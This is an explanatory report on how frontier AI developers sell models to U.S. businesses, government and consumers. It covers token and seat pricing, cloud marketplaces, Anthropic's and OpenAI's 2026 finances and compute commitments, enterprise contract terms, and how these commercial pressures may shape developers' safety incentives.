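# How frontier AI is sold to U.S. businesses, government and consumers, and how sales shape developers' incentives

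## What do frontier AI developers sell, and how do they charge?

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available. The main ones selling in the United States are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models and the ChatGPT assistant; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. OpenAI and Anthropic get nearly all their income from their models, while Google has other large businesses. In October 2026 Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document that U.S. law requires before such a sale, describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

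All three companies sell the use of large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to read a request and write a response. These models can now also write software, search the web and operate other programs. A company must spend a large amount on training a model before it can sell its use. Running the model also costs money, because every response occupies specialised chips in a data centre. Ordinary office software costs its maker almost nothing each time someone uses it, and this difference explains much of what is unusual about AI pricing.

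Each developer also has a usage policy, which lists what customers may and may not do with its models, and a safety framework, which sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Both can reduce sales, e.g. when a test delays a launch or a rule excludes a buyer. How a developer makes money may therefore affect how it writes these rules and how closely it follows them.

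### Assistants, programming access and agents

The chat assistant is the product most people know. A user types or speaks to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in a browser or an app, and the model replies. Individuals use an assistant for free or pay for a monthly subscription, and employers buy accounts for their staff.

Through an application programming interface (API), a customer's own software can send text to a model and receive text back without a person taking part. An insurer might use an API to have a model sort claims overnight, and a start-up might build its whole product around the model.

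An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps. It plans, runs programs or searches, looks at the results and continues until the task is done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents for writing software, and both companies also sell agents for general office work. On its product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic describes the model as its most capable on general sale for technical work. The company reports that it can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are helper agents working on parts of the job. Work on that scale uses far more computing than a conversation does.

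Developers often use the same model in all of these products. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to individual subscribers, business teams and programmers. Developers also reserve some models for customers they have vetted, sometimes at a higher price. OpenAI requires approval for GPT-6 Cyber, a model for computer security work, and charges twice as much for it as for GPT-6 Astra, the general flagship of the same generation. But Anthropic listed its restricted model Mythos 5.1 at the same price as Fable 5.1, which anyone could buy.

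### Three routes to the customer

A developer can sell directly. Small buyers sign up online with a card, and large ones negotiate with a sales team.

A developer can also sell through a cloud marketplace, a store run by Amazon, Google or Microsoft where customers buy its models. This is convenient for buyers, who are charged through a cloud supplier they already pay, and it gives the developer the help of the cloud company's sales force. These stores brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

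The cloud company takes a cut of sales made through it. Amazon and Google received about 16 cents of each dollar that Anthropic sold through them in 2025, according to a Reuters calculation reported in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Anthropic sets the price, counts the full sale as revenue and records the cut as a marketing expense. OpenAI has told investors that this method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars; Anthropic replies that it follows established accounting rules for the principal party to a sale. Amazon and Google also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and compete with it, and they can see its prices and terms. Anthropic has warned investors that this knowledge could influence how much computing capacity the two firms allot to it and how hard they promote its models.

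Finally, people may use a model through another company's software, such as a customer-service system or a word processor. The software maker pays the developer and decides how to charge its own customers. The developer may never deal with the people who use its model, and they may not know whose model it is.

### Tokens, seats and other ways to charge

Developers usually bill by the token, a small unit of text, often a piece of a word, that a model reads or writes. OpenAI meters three kinds for its large business customers. Input tokens are what the model reads, cached input tokens are text the system has already processed and stored so that it is cheap to read again, and output tokens are what the model writes. Each kind has its own price per million tokens, and the bill for a request is the sum of the three charges.

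Rates vary greatly by model. These are standard prices in late 2026, in U.S. dollars per million tokens. The OpenAI figures are for its agents under token-based business contracts.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
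| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI, approved customers) | $20.00 | $2.00 | $100.00 |

Output costs five times as much as input for each of these models, and Astra costs eighty times as much as Luna for both. Both companies double the price for faster responses on their newest flagship models, and Anthropic halves it for batch jobs, which customers submit in bulk.

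Consumption pricing is any charge that rises with use, usually per million tokens. Seat pricing is a fixed monthly fee per user, and seats usually come with a usage limit. A Premium seat in OpenAI's plan for smaller firms costs $100 a month on an annual contract and allows five times the use of a Standard seat, according to the company's help page *Managing billing and seats in ChatGPT Business*. The limit roughly caps how much each user can cost OpenAI.

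A developer that offers a free tier covers the cost of running it, limits how much people can use it, and hopes that some users will subscribe later or that advertisers will pay to reach the rest. Anthropic has no advertising business and earns its income from metered use and subscriptions, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*.

Some software makers go further and charge for results. *AI agents are changing how businesses pay for software* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Atlassian, which sells project-management software, scheduled new billing meters for December 3, 2026, including one that counts certain customer requests that an AI agent resolves without passing them to a person.

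### The move from seats to consumption

Vendors have traditionally sold business software by the seat, charging a fee for each user, and the first business plans for AI assistants did the same. Agents made this pricing hard to sustain. Typing speed limits how much computing an employee can use by chatting with an assistant, but one who starts ten agents in a morning may use more than the rest of the department. Nordqvist writes that the number of employees at a company no longer shows how much work it can run through its software.

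Anthropic began changing its business contracts in November 2025, according to a spokesperson, and by February 2026 it was putting all new Enterprise plan customers on usage-based billing, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Jacking Up the Price for Power Users*. Existing customers switch when they renew. The previous plan cost up to $200 per user per month, and the new one cost $20 plus usage, according to *Anthropic shifts Claude Enterprise to usage-based billing* (2026) in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. The newsletter attributes the change to agents reducing the profit on subscriptions. It also cites one software licensing consultant who expected bills for heavy users to double or triple, an estimate made before most renewals had taken place.

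Anthropic now charges Enterprise customers a seat fee that covers only access, and bills every token separately at the same rates that programmers pay (*How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*).

OpenAI still sells seats with built-in limits to smaller customers through its Business plan. Since August 24, 2026, a new Business subscription can have at most 200 seats, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business General FAQ* directs larger buyers to the Enterprise plan. Enterprise customers draw on a shared pool of prepaid credits or pay in dollars by the token. Microsoft has also moved toward charging by use. From December 1, 2026, it turns on usage-based billing by default for new Copilot Business licences sold through its partners, according to Frontier's *Microsoft Makes Metered AI Default-On for Copilot Business CSP Sales* (2026). Consumption pricing has rapidly displaced seats in private firms and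 is now spreading to federal agencies, according to Wilkinson's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026).

The change swaps the risks that buyers and sellers carry. Under seat pricing, the seller loses when customers use the product heavily (up to any ceiling it has set) and profits from unused seats. Under consumption pricing, the buyer pays for heavy use, and the seller earns less when use is light. Wilkinson cites Gartner's warning that costs are hard to predict because sellers do not make clear how they count tokens, and Forrester's warning that a few heavy users can run up a disproportionate share of the bill.

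Buyers can cap spending for the whole firm or for each person, but the default settings differ. A company that signs up online for Anthropic's Enterprise plan buys credit in advance, and use stops when the credit runs out. OpenAI sets the overage limit for Enterprise customers on credits to "No limit" by default, according to its *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*. Unless someone changes that setting, work can continue past the prepaid amount, and OpenAI may bill for the excess.

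Sellers shift part of the risk of low use back to buyers through spending commitments. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has been steering large customers towards multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel, which offer cheaper tokens in exchange for a fixed minimum spend.

### An illustrative bill

Suppose a firm buys 1,000 seats at $30 a month. It pays $30,000 whatever its staff do.

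Suppose the firm pays by the token instead. Each of its 1,000 employees runs 20 tasks a month, each task uses 200,000 tokens, and the price averages $5 per million tokens. (This is the average if input costs $2, output costs $10, and three of every eight tokens are output.) The firm uses 1,000 × 20 × 200,000 = 4 billion tokens a month and pays $20,000. If the model uses twice as many tokens for the same tasks, the firm pays $40,000.

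To see the seller's side, add an assumption: running the model costs the seller $2 per million tokens.

| Per month | 200,000 tokens a task | 400,000 tokens a task |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's running cost | $8,000 | $16,000 |
| Firm pays by the seat | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Seller keeps | $22,000 | $14,000 |
| Firm pays by the token | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Seller keeps | $12,000 | $24,000 |

Doubling the length of the work costs the company that charges by the seat $8,000 and earns the company that charges by the token $12,000. A company paid by the seat therefore gains from short answers, cheap models and light use, at least until dissatisfied customers decline to renew. Charging by the token instead makes it profitable to give long answers and to run agents that take more steps than the task needs.

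Competition limits how much developers gain from long answers. Customers want a finished task, and a rival whose model does the same task at the same rate with half the tokens will charge half as much. Customers can test this by running one job on two models. Many can also act on the result quickly. Kahn reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes under contracts that let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra cost the same per token of ordinary input and output, and each is a fifth cheaper than its maker's earlier flagship at $10 and $50. These equal cuts suggest that the two companies compete on price, though matching prices do not prove that the competition is fierce.

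The limit is weaker where customers cannot see what they are buying. A lower price per token may not save money if the new model uses more tokens. Many models let the user choose a level of reasoning effort, which is how much work the model does before it answers. OpenAI tells customers that a higher level does not change the price per token but can increase the number of tokens used, and so the total cost. The extra tokens may well improve the answer, but on an open-ended task with no obvious right length, a customer will struggle to tell useful work from padding. Minimum-spend contracts also weaken the limit, because a firm that has promised to spend the money gains less by switching.

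### Three commercial pressures

Billing is only one source of a developer's incentives. Selling AI puts three pressures on a developer that have different causes and would affect safety in different ways, though it is easy to group them all as "competition".

A developer's financial commitments put it under pressure to grow. Anthropic has committed to buying computing power years ahead, and must pay for much of it no matter how little its customers use. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," it told investors, in a passage that Kahn quotes. A company with the same contracts would face this pressure even if it had no rivals. The pressure affects which customers a developer is willing to sell to, and how readily it would give up a large one over a point of principle.

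Rivals put pressure on developers to release first, which mainly affects how long they test a model before launch. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) finds Anthropic claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Mowshowitz concludes that the company will slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort, and links its slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to a period when its models compared poorly with others in practical use. Consumption pricing probably adds to the pressure to release first, because a customer that pays by the token can move its work to a new model soon after release, while one that has paid for a year of seats has little reason to switch before renewal.

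Pressure to give customers what they want affects what a model will do, what it refuses and what the developer records. This pressure can push in different directions, because customers may want reliability and security as well as fewer refusals. For example, some businesses want their supplier to keep none of their data, but Anthropic by default keeps what customers send to its Fable models for 30 days so that it can monitor for dangerous use. The company is preparing a version of the monitoring that runs on data held in the customer's own systems. Until that version is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without Anthropic keeping their data.

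## How much do the developers earn, and what must that revenue pay for?

Some developers face more pressure to grow than others because they earn and owe very different amounts. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, so outsiders know its finances mainly from leaked documents and people familiar with what it tells investors.

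### Anthropic's two losses

Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion in that period (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running a business, such as computing and salaries, exceed its revenue. A net loss also includes financing and other items outside daily operations. Anthropic's largest such item was a $72.4 billion accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

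If an investor lends a company $1 billion through such a note and the company's value then doubles, the investor could claim shares worth $2 billion. The company records the extra $1 billion it owes as a loss, although it has paid nobody anything. Anthropic's notes became more valuable because investors came to value the company much more highly. Most of the net loss therefore comes from the rising share value, and the operating loss is a better guide to whether selling AI is profitable. Mowshowitz goes further and treats Anthropic as profitable, since the notes have in effect already become shares.

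Even the operating loss includes costs that use no cash. Without share-based pay and certain charitable contributions, Anthropic made a profit of $1.6 billion in the half, about 10% of revenue. Adjusted figures like this one make a company look more profitable than it is, because staff who received no shares would presumably want more money. Anthropic's operations also brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, whereas in the same period of 2025 they used $1.5 billion more than they brought in.

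Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue rose 47% to $17.0 billion, slightly above the $16.8 billion in early reports, but operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. Anthropic mainly blames computing power it bought at short notice, which cost about $5 billion according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. It also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced the quarter's revenue growth by about $600 million.

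### Most of the computing bill is for research

Anthropic spends less on answering customers' requests than on research. Kahn reports that answering requests cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue, while computing and infrastructure for research and future models cost $9.7 billion. *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a lower figure of $8.945 billion for compute and infrastructure expenses in the same half. Even if that figure includes the cost of answering requests, research cost more than twice as much as answering them.

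On these numbers, Anthropic could make a large profit if it stopped training new models. The profit probably would not last, because customers would switch once a rival's models were clearly better. Current sales pay for the next model, which must then sell well enough to pay for the one after it.

### Large customers and cloud companies

Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. About 79% of it came from consumption pricing and the rest from subscriptions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Five customers supplied about a quarter of the total, or roughly $1.7 billion each on average. Losing one would reduce Anthropic's revenue by about 5%, so each has considerable bargaining power over prices, usage rules and safeguards.

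Below the top five, Anthropic's customer base is broad. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) counts nearly 2,000 customers that pay at least $1 million a year, including 250 that pay $10 million or more. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest U.S. companies by revenue, pay $100,000 a year. Anthropic found that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers who were breaking its rules.

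Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic, but they also earn money from it by renting it computers and taking a cut of its sales through their marketplaces, which make up nearly half of its total sales. Anthropic must pay the three companies at least $276 billion in the coming years, whether or not it uses the computing capacity, with about $121 billion going to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

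A cloud company that promoted Claude less would therefore hurt Anthropic's sales without reducing what Anthropic owes it. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft can collect their $276 billion only if Anthropic stays in business, which gives them a reason to keep selling its models.

### OpenAI earns less and loses more

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second and almost three times as much as a year earlier. Its adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, according to documents described in Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to about $1.09.

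| Billions of U.S. dollars, 2026 | Anthropic, Q2 | Anthropic, Q3 | OpenAI, Q2 | OpenAI, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.6 | 17.0 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | 2.2 | 2.5 | −10.1 | −10.9 |
| As a share of revenue | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |

Some reports put OpenAI's third-quarter loss at $13.5 billion. That figure includes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, which the adjusted loss leaves out, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. The article also cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that revenue from business customers doubled during the quarter and now makes up more than half of the total. OpenAI, which became famous for a consumer product, therefore depends on the market in which Anthropic is strongest.

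The two companies' revenues are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI counts only its own share of some partners' sales, while Anthropic counts the full price. If half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came through marketplaces that kept 16% of it, the share that Amazon and Google took in 2025, subtracting their cut would lower Anthropic's revenue from $17.0 billion to about $15.6 billion, still well above OpenAI's. Anthropic's revenue would fall below OpenAI's only if one excluded most of its marketplace sales, which would be hard to justify because Anthropic receives most of the money from them.

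OpenAI's growth then stalled. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its own expectations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The *Journal* attributed this partly to GPT-6.2's poor reception, but that model went on sale only in mid-November, so it can hardly explain the lack of growth in October. OpenAI replied that its advertising business is growing quickly and that it has only begun to realise the technology's economic potential.

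### How a $70 billion run rate became $50 billion

A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year. If a company sells $4 billion of services in a month, its run rate is $48 billion, even if it sold much less in earlier months or sells less in later ones. Companies don't have to use a standard method to calculate it, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini which method it uses. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI adds its revenue from active subscriptions in a period to a projection of a year's metered use, based on recent data.

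On September 29, 2026, *Scoop* reported that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion, up more than 70% since the start of July (Mills 2026). Nine days later, the *Financial Times* put the run rate at almost $50 billion.

*OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) collects several differing accounts of the mistake. The *Financial Times* wrote that investors had produced the higher number while trying to put OpenAI's revenue on the same basis as Anthropic's. The Information, a technology news site, traced it to a single investor, who estimated it after OpenAI's finance chief said that the run rate had grown 70% over the quarter. Reuters reported that OpenAI itself had indicated the number to investors at a separate event, but a source told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI.

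The $70 billion figure may come from applying the right growth rate to the wrong starting point. If growth of 70% ended at $50 billion, it started from about $29 billion, which fits second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion (a pace of $27 billion a year). To end at $70 billion, it would have had to start from about $41 billion. An earlier report had put the run rate above $40 billion in mid-August, but that number included money from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models, which OpenAI had stopped receiving around April.

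The $70 billion figure reappeared as a forecast on October 9, when Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected to reach that pace by the end of the year. Someone who read only the headlines could have mistaken $70 billion for OpenAI's annual sales, although it had sold $10 billion in its best quarter.

Run rates can also make a business look worse than it is. If OpenAI stayed at a $50 billion pace through the fourth quarter, it would take in $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter, because rising sales had pushed the run rate at the end of September well above that quarter's average. A flat run rate means that OpenAI's monthly sales stopped growing in October and November, but its quarterly revenue can still rise.

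### Developers with other income

Google's parent company, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising and also has a large cloud business. It can pay for Gemini out of those profits, and could delay a new model for several months without risking its ability to pay its bills. But it has its own reason to hurry, because people who ask a rival's chat assistant their questions may stop using Google's search engine, where it sells advertising. Google also gains from Anthropic's growth, as an investor and as a supplier of computing power.

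Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, likewise pays for its AI models largely from advertising. xAI, the maker of the Grok models, belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. SpaceX raised $75 billion by selling shares to the public in June 2026, and it also rents computing power to Anthropic. Fried reports that Anthropic's payments may reach $3.1 billion a month, and $120.5 billion in total through 2029, although either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, would pay SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as OpenAI earned from all its customers in the third quarter.

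### How much computing has Anthropic promised to buy?

Reports of Anthropic's commitments range from $475 billion to $900.9 billion. They come from different versions of the filing and count different things.

| Document | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Draft seen by Reuters, September 2026 | $518 billion | Future cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations |
| Public filing, October 26 | At least $475 billion | Cloud computing purchases from major partners |
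| Public filing, October 26 | Up to $750 billion | The same purchases plus leases of computing chips |
| Amended filing, November 2 | $895.4 billion | All purchases and leases, including contracts signed after September 30 and leases that have not started |
| Amended filing, November 10 | $900.9 billion | All purchases and leases, updated |

Other readers of the October filing reached different totals. Forlini (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, an investor quoted by Fried counts $637 billion, and Mowshowitz estimates roughly $800 billion. They probably differ over which leases and conditional deals to include. The November 10 total is the most complete and the most recent.

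Anthropic could end up paying less or more than that total. About $213.8 billion of the slightly smaller November 2 total is for contracts that Anthropic or a supplier can end, or that take effect only if certain conditions are met. The total also leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements with no fixed price.

At the third-quarter pace Anthropic earns about $68 billion a year, so $800 billion would be about 12 years of revenue and $900.9 billion about 13. But the payments stretch over nearly two decades and are much heavier at the start. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule:

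- $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026.
- $451.6 billion falls before the end of 2030.
- Almost all of the remainder, about $449 billion, falls between 2031 and 2045.

The commitments average about $106 billion a year through 2030 and about $30 billion a year after that, so the next four years are the difficult ones. Anthropic has promised to spend slightly more on computing in the first of those years than it would earn in total at its present pace, and it must also pay salaries.

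This is less alarming if growth continues. Another quarter of growth like the third quarter's would raise Anthropic's annualized revenue to about $100 billion, close to the average it must pay each year through 2030. If growth stopped, the company could not meet its commitments from revenue. It has told investors that it expects its growth rate to decline over time.

### Why fixed bills create pressure to grow

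Some of Anthropic's long-term contracts are take-or-pay, so it must pay for the capacity even if it does not use it. Its customers have committed to spend far less. Kahn reports that in June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, less than it earned in the following quarter.

Suppose a developer sells $120 million of services a month and spends $100 million on computing, which leaves it $20 million. It then loses a customer worth $30 million a month because it refused to relax a rule. If it pays only for the computing it uses, its costs fall to $75 million and it still makes $15 million. If it has signed a take-or-pay contract, it must pay the full $100 million regardless of use, and it loses $10 million. The contract therefore raises the cost of the refusal from $5 million a month to $30 million.

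A delayed launch has much the same effect, because the developer still pays for capacity it reserved for the new model's customers. The example overstates the cost somewhat, because a developer can use spare chips for research, which already takes most of Anthropic's computing budget, and may be able to sell the capacity to other customers. But research brings in no revenue for some time, while the bills are due every month.

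Developers could avoid the problem by renting computing power only when they need it. Anthropic did some of this in the third quarter and made an operating loss. It told investors that computing power rented this way "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic plans to replace it with long-term capacity, including data centres dedicated to its own use, which will lower the cost of each token but make it harder to cut spending if sales fall.

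At a conference in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a company may lose customers to competitors if it orders too little capacity and may be unable to pay if it orders too much. He said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it could meet its obligations even if demand fell short. If the company has kept to that rule, its commitments are less risky than their size suggests. But the scenario is Anthropic's own forecast, and the company's growth can change quickly, as when its quarterly rate fell from 144% to 47% within three months.

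### Cash can buy time

Other figures on Anthropic's finances are more reassuring. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion from investors and still held $131 billion of it. By the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The share sale raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together with the September total, that comes to about $228 billion, more than three times the computing payments due in the first year.

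A company in that position can afford to delay a product. If holding back a new model for three months cost Anthropic a fifth of a quarter's revenue, the loss would be about $3.4 billion, or 1.5% of the money available to it. A company running out of cash might have to release the model whatever its tests had found. Revenue can make a developer safer in this respect, because one that covers its costs from revenue does not need to impress new investors every few months.

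OpenAI could less easily afford a delay. A source told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet, but it expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. At that rate the money would last a little under three years, so OpenAI could still pay for a delay of a few months. The delay might do more harm to its fundraising. OpenAI is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target valuation, and investors who already worry about flat sales would have to wait longer for a new product.

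Having money also does not determine how a company will use it. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic profitable and well funded, but finds that its filing plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety.

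## How do large and small businesses buy and use frontier AI?

OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on business customers to pay their computing bills. These customers range from banks with legal departments to small shops run by their owners. Large companies negotiate their contracts, while small ones usually accept the standard terms, so large companies have much more power to demand safety and reliability from a developer.

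### A large company's purchase, step by step

Take an insurer in the Fortune 500 that wants a model to read incoming claims and pass the doubtful ones to staff. (The insurer is imaginary, but the contract terms are real.)

The insurer begins with a pilot in which a small team runs the model on a few hundred old claims with known correct outcomes and counts the mistakes. It should avoid preview features, at least with real customer data. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services under its standard services agreement, and does not put them through the same security measures and audits as its finished products.

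If the pilot goes well, the insurer's security staff check how the developer protects data. Anthropic offers buyers its SOC 2 Type II reports, in which an outside auditor tests whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. OpenAI supplies its audit reports on written request, at most once a year. These reports cover data protection, not how often the model misreads a claim or whether it could help someone build a weapon, which is the kind of danger that safety frameworks address.

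The lawyers then negotiate the contract, and the two companies sign an order form that sets the contract's length, the price and any minimum spend. A hospital group would also need a separate healthcare addendum before it could give patient records to OpenAI's models.

Next, engineers connect the model to the insurer's own systems. An agent that can search the claims database, send email and approve payments is much more useful than an assistant that works only with what an employee types, but its mistakes can do more damage. The engineers therefore have to decide which records the agent may read and which actions need a person's approval.

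The insurer can then extend the system from one office to thousands of staff. Spending may rise faster than managers expect, because OpenAI lets a customer's authorised purchasers add licences inside the product. OpenAI holds the customer responsible for understanding the settings that allow this.

An OpenAI customer that wants to leave or cut back at renewal must give notice at least 30 days before the next term starts. If the customer reduces its licences or its minimum spend, OpenAI may withdraw the discounts given for the larger purchase.

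### The terms that buyers negotiate

Large buyers care a lot about who can use their data. OpenAI promises not to use business customers' content to improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* bar the company from training models on such content. So by default, a developer gets money but no training data from its business customers. Both companies also let the customer own what the model writes.

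A customer who publishes AI output might infringe a copyright without knowing it, because AI models learn from text and images that other people made. In its *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, OpenAI agrees to cover such claims for customers of its API and Enterprise plans. It will not pay if the customer should have known that the output was likely to infringe, or if the customer modified the output or combined it with products from elsewhere. Read literally, the exception for modified or combined output could remove much of the protection for software, since programmers routinely edit generated code and combine it with other code. OpenAI also will not pay if the customer switched off or ignored OpenAI's filtering or safety features, which gives customers a financial reason to leave them on.

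Buyers also want a service-level agreement (SLA), which commits the supplier to a minimum uptime and usually to a refund if it falls short. According to Redress Compliance's *The SLA Gap in Enterprise AI Contracts*, AI developers' standard terms include no such guarantee, while Microsoft guarantees 99.9% monthly uptime for OpenAI models sold through its Azure cloud, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Redress Compliance sells advice on negotiating contracts, so it gains from making standard ones look bad, but OpenAI's agreement does disclaim responsibility for delays and interruptions. The guarantee is one reason for a large firm to buy through a cloud marketplace.

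Redress Compliance advises buyers to cap price increases at renewal, agree in advance what they will pay for use above their commitment, and base their minimum spend on a cautious forecast. A buyer that overestimates its needs can't cancel its minimum commitment to OpenAI in most circumstances. If the contract ends, any unpaid part of the commitment is due immediately, unless the customer ended the contract because of a breach or similar cause.

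### Who pays when something goes wrong

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement makes the customer solely responsible for checking whether the model's output is accurate and suitable. It also limits what either company can recover from the other to the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with exceptions such as gross negligence. The 2026 version keeps the limit and the binding commitments, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a summary written by a model.

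OpenAI accepts broader liability for security failures than for inaccurate answers. Business contracts usually exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits, from what each side may owe the other. OpenAI's agreement does too, except when OpenAI breaches its security obligations. Even then, the 12-month limit applies. OpenAI therefore has a direct financial reason to protect a customer's data and a weaker one to make its answers accurate, where the customer's main recourse is to stop buying.

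People outside the contract have even less protection. Suppose the insurer builds a claims tool on OpenAI's API, the tool wrongly rejects a claim, and the policyholder sues OpenAI. The insurer has agreed to cover OpenAI's costs because the lawsuit arises from the insurer's own application. The policyholder's loss is an external harm, meaning damage to someone who is neither the seller nor the buyer. The contract gives the insurer a reason to be careful, but it moves part of the cost away from OpenAI, which trained the model.

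If an OpenAI update materially reduces what the service can do, the customer has five business days to decide whether to end the contract. A customer may also leave if OpenAI materially weakens its security measures. The security term supports safety, but the term on lost functions might work against it, because a new safeguard that blocked a customer's main use could arguably count as a reduction. OpenAI would then risk losing the customer by adding the safeguard during the contract. It is unclear whether a customer who left would still owe the rest of its minimum spend.

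### Engineers inside the customer's firm

Many companies buy access to a model and then fail to do much with it. Developers have responded by sending forward deployed engineers, who work inside a customer's organisation and build AI systems for it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all hiring them by June 2026 (Liang, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers*).

In May 2026, OpenAI set up a separate business for this work, the OpenAI Deployment Company, with more than $4 billion of initial investment (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI owns most of the company and controls it, and the other backers are 19 investment firms and consultancies, led by the private equity firm TPG. OpenAI agreed at the same time to buy the consulting firm Tomoro, which would add about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. In July, the Deployment Company agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, bringing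 the number of engineers into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

An engagement starts with a study of where AI could be most useful to the customer. The engineers and the customer's managers pick a few tasks, and the engineers then build and test a system that connects OpenAI's models to the customer's data and tools. One to five engineers usually join a customer for a few months to several years, according to 赵's Wallstreetcn article *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report.

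OpenAI also has an internal team of such engineers. The newsletter Engineering Leadership reports that the company wants to keep this team fairly small and use it to learn what its product and research staff should work on. According to the newsletter, the OpenAI Deployment Company will meanwhile expand to serve more customers. Engineers who watch a model fail at a bank's real work can report faults that a laboratory test would miss, and they also learn which features would sell.

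A week before OpenAI announced its venture, Anthropic announced one with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) says the venture is intended for mid-sized firms, such as community banks and regional health systems, that lack the staff to build AI systems themselves. Consulting firms such as Accenture, Deloitte and PwC do this work for Anthropic's largest customers.

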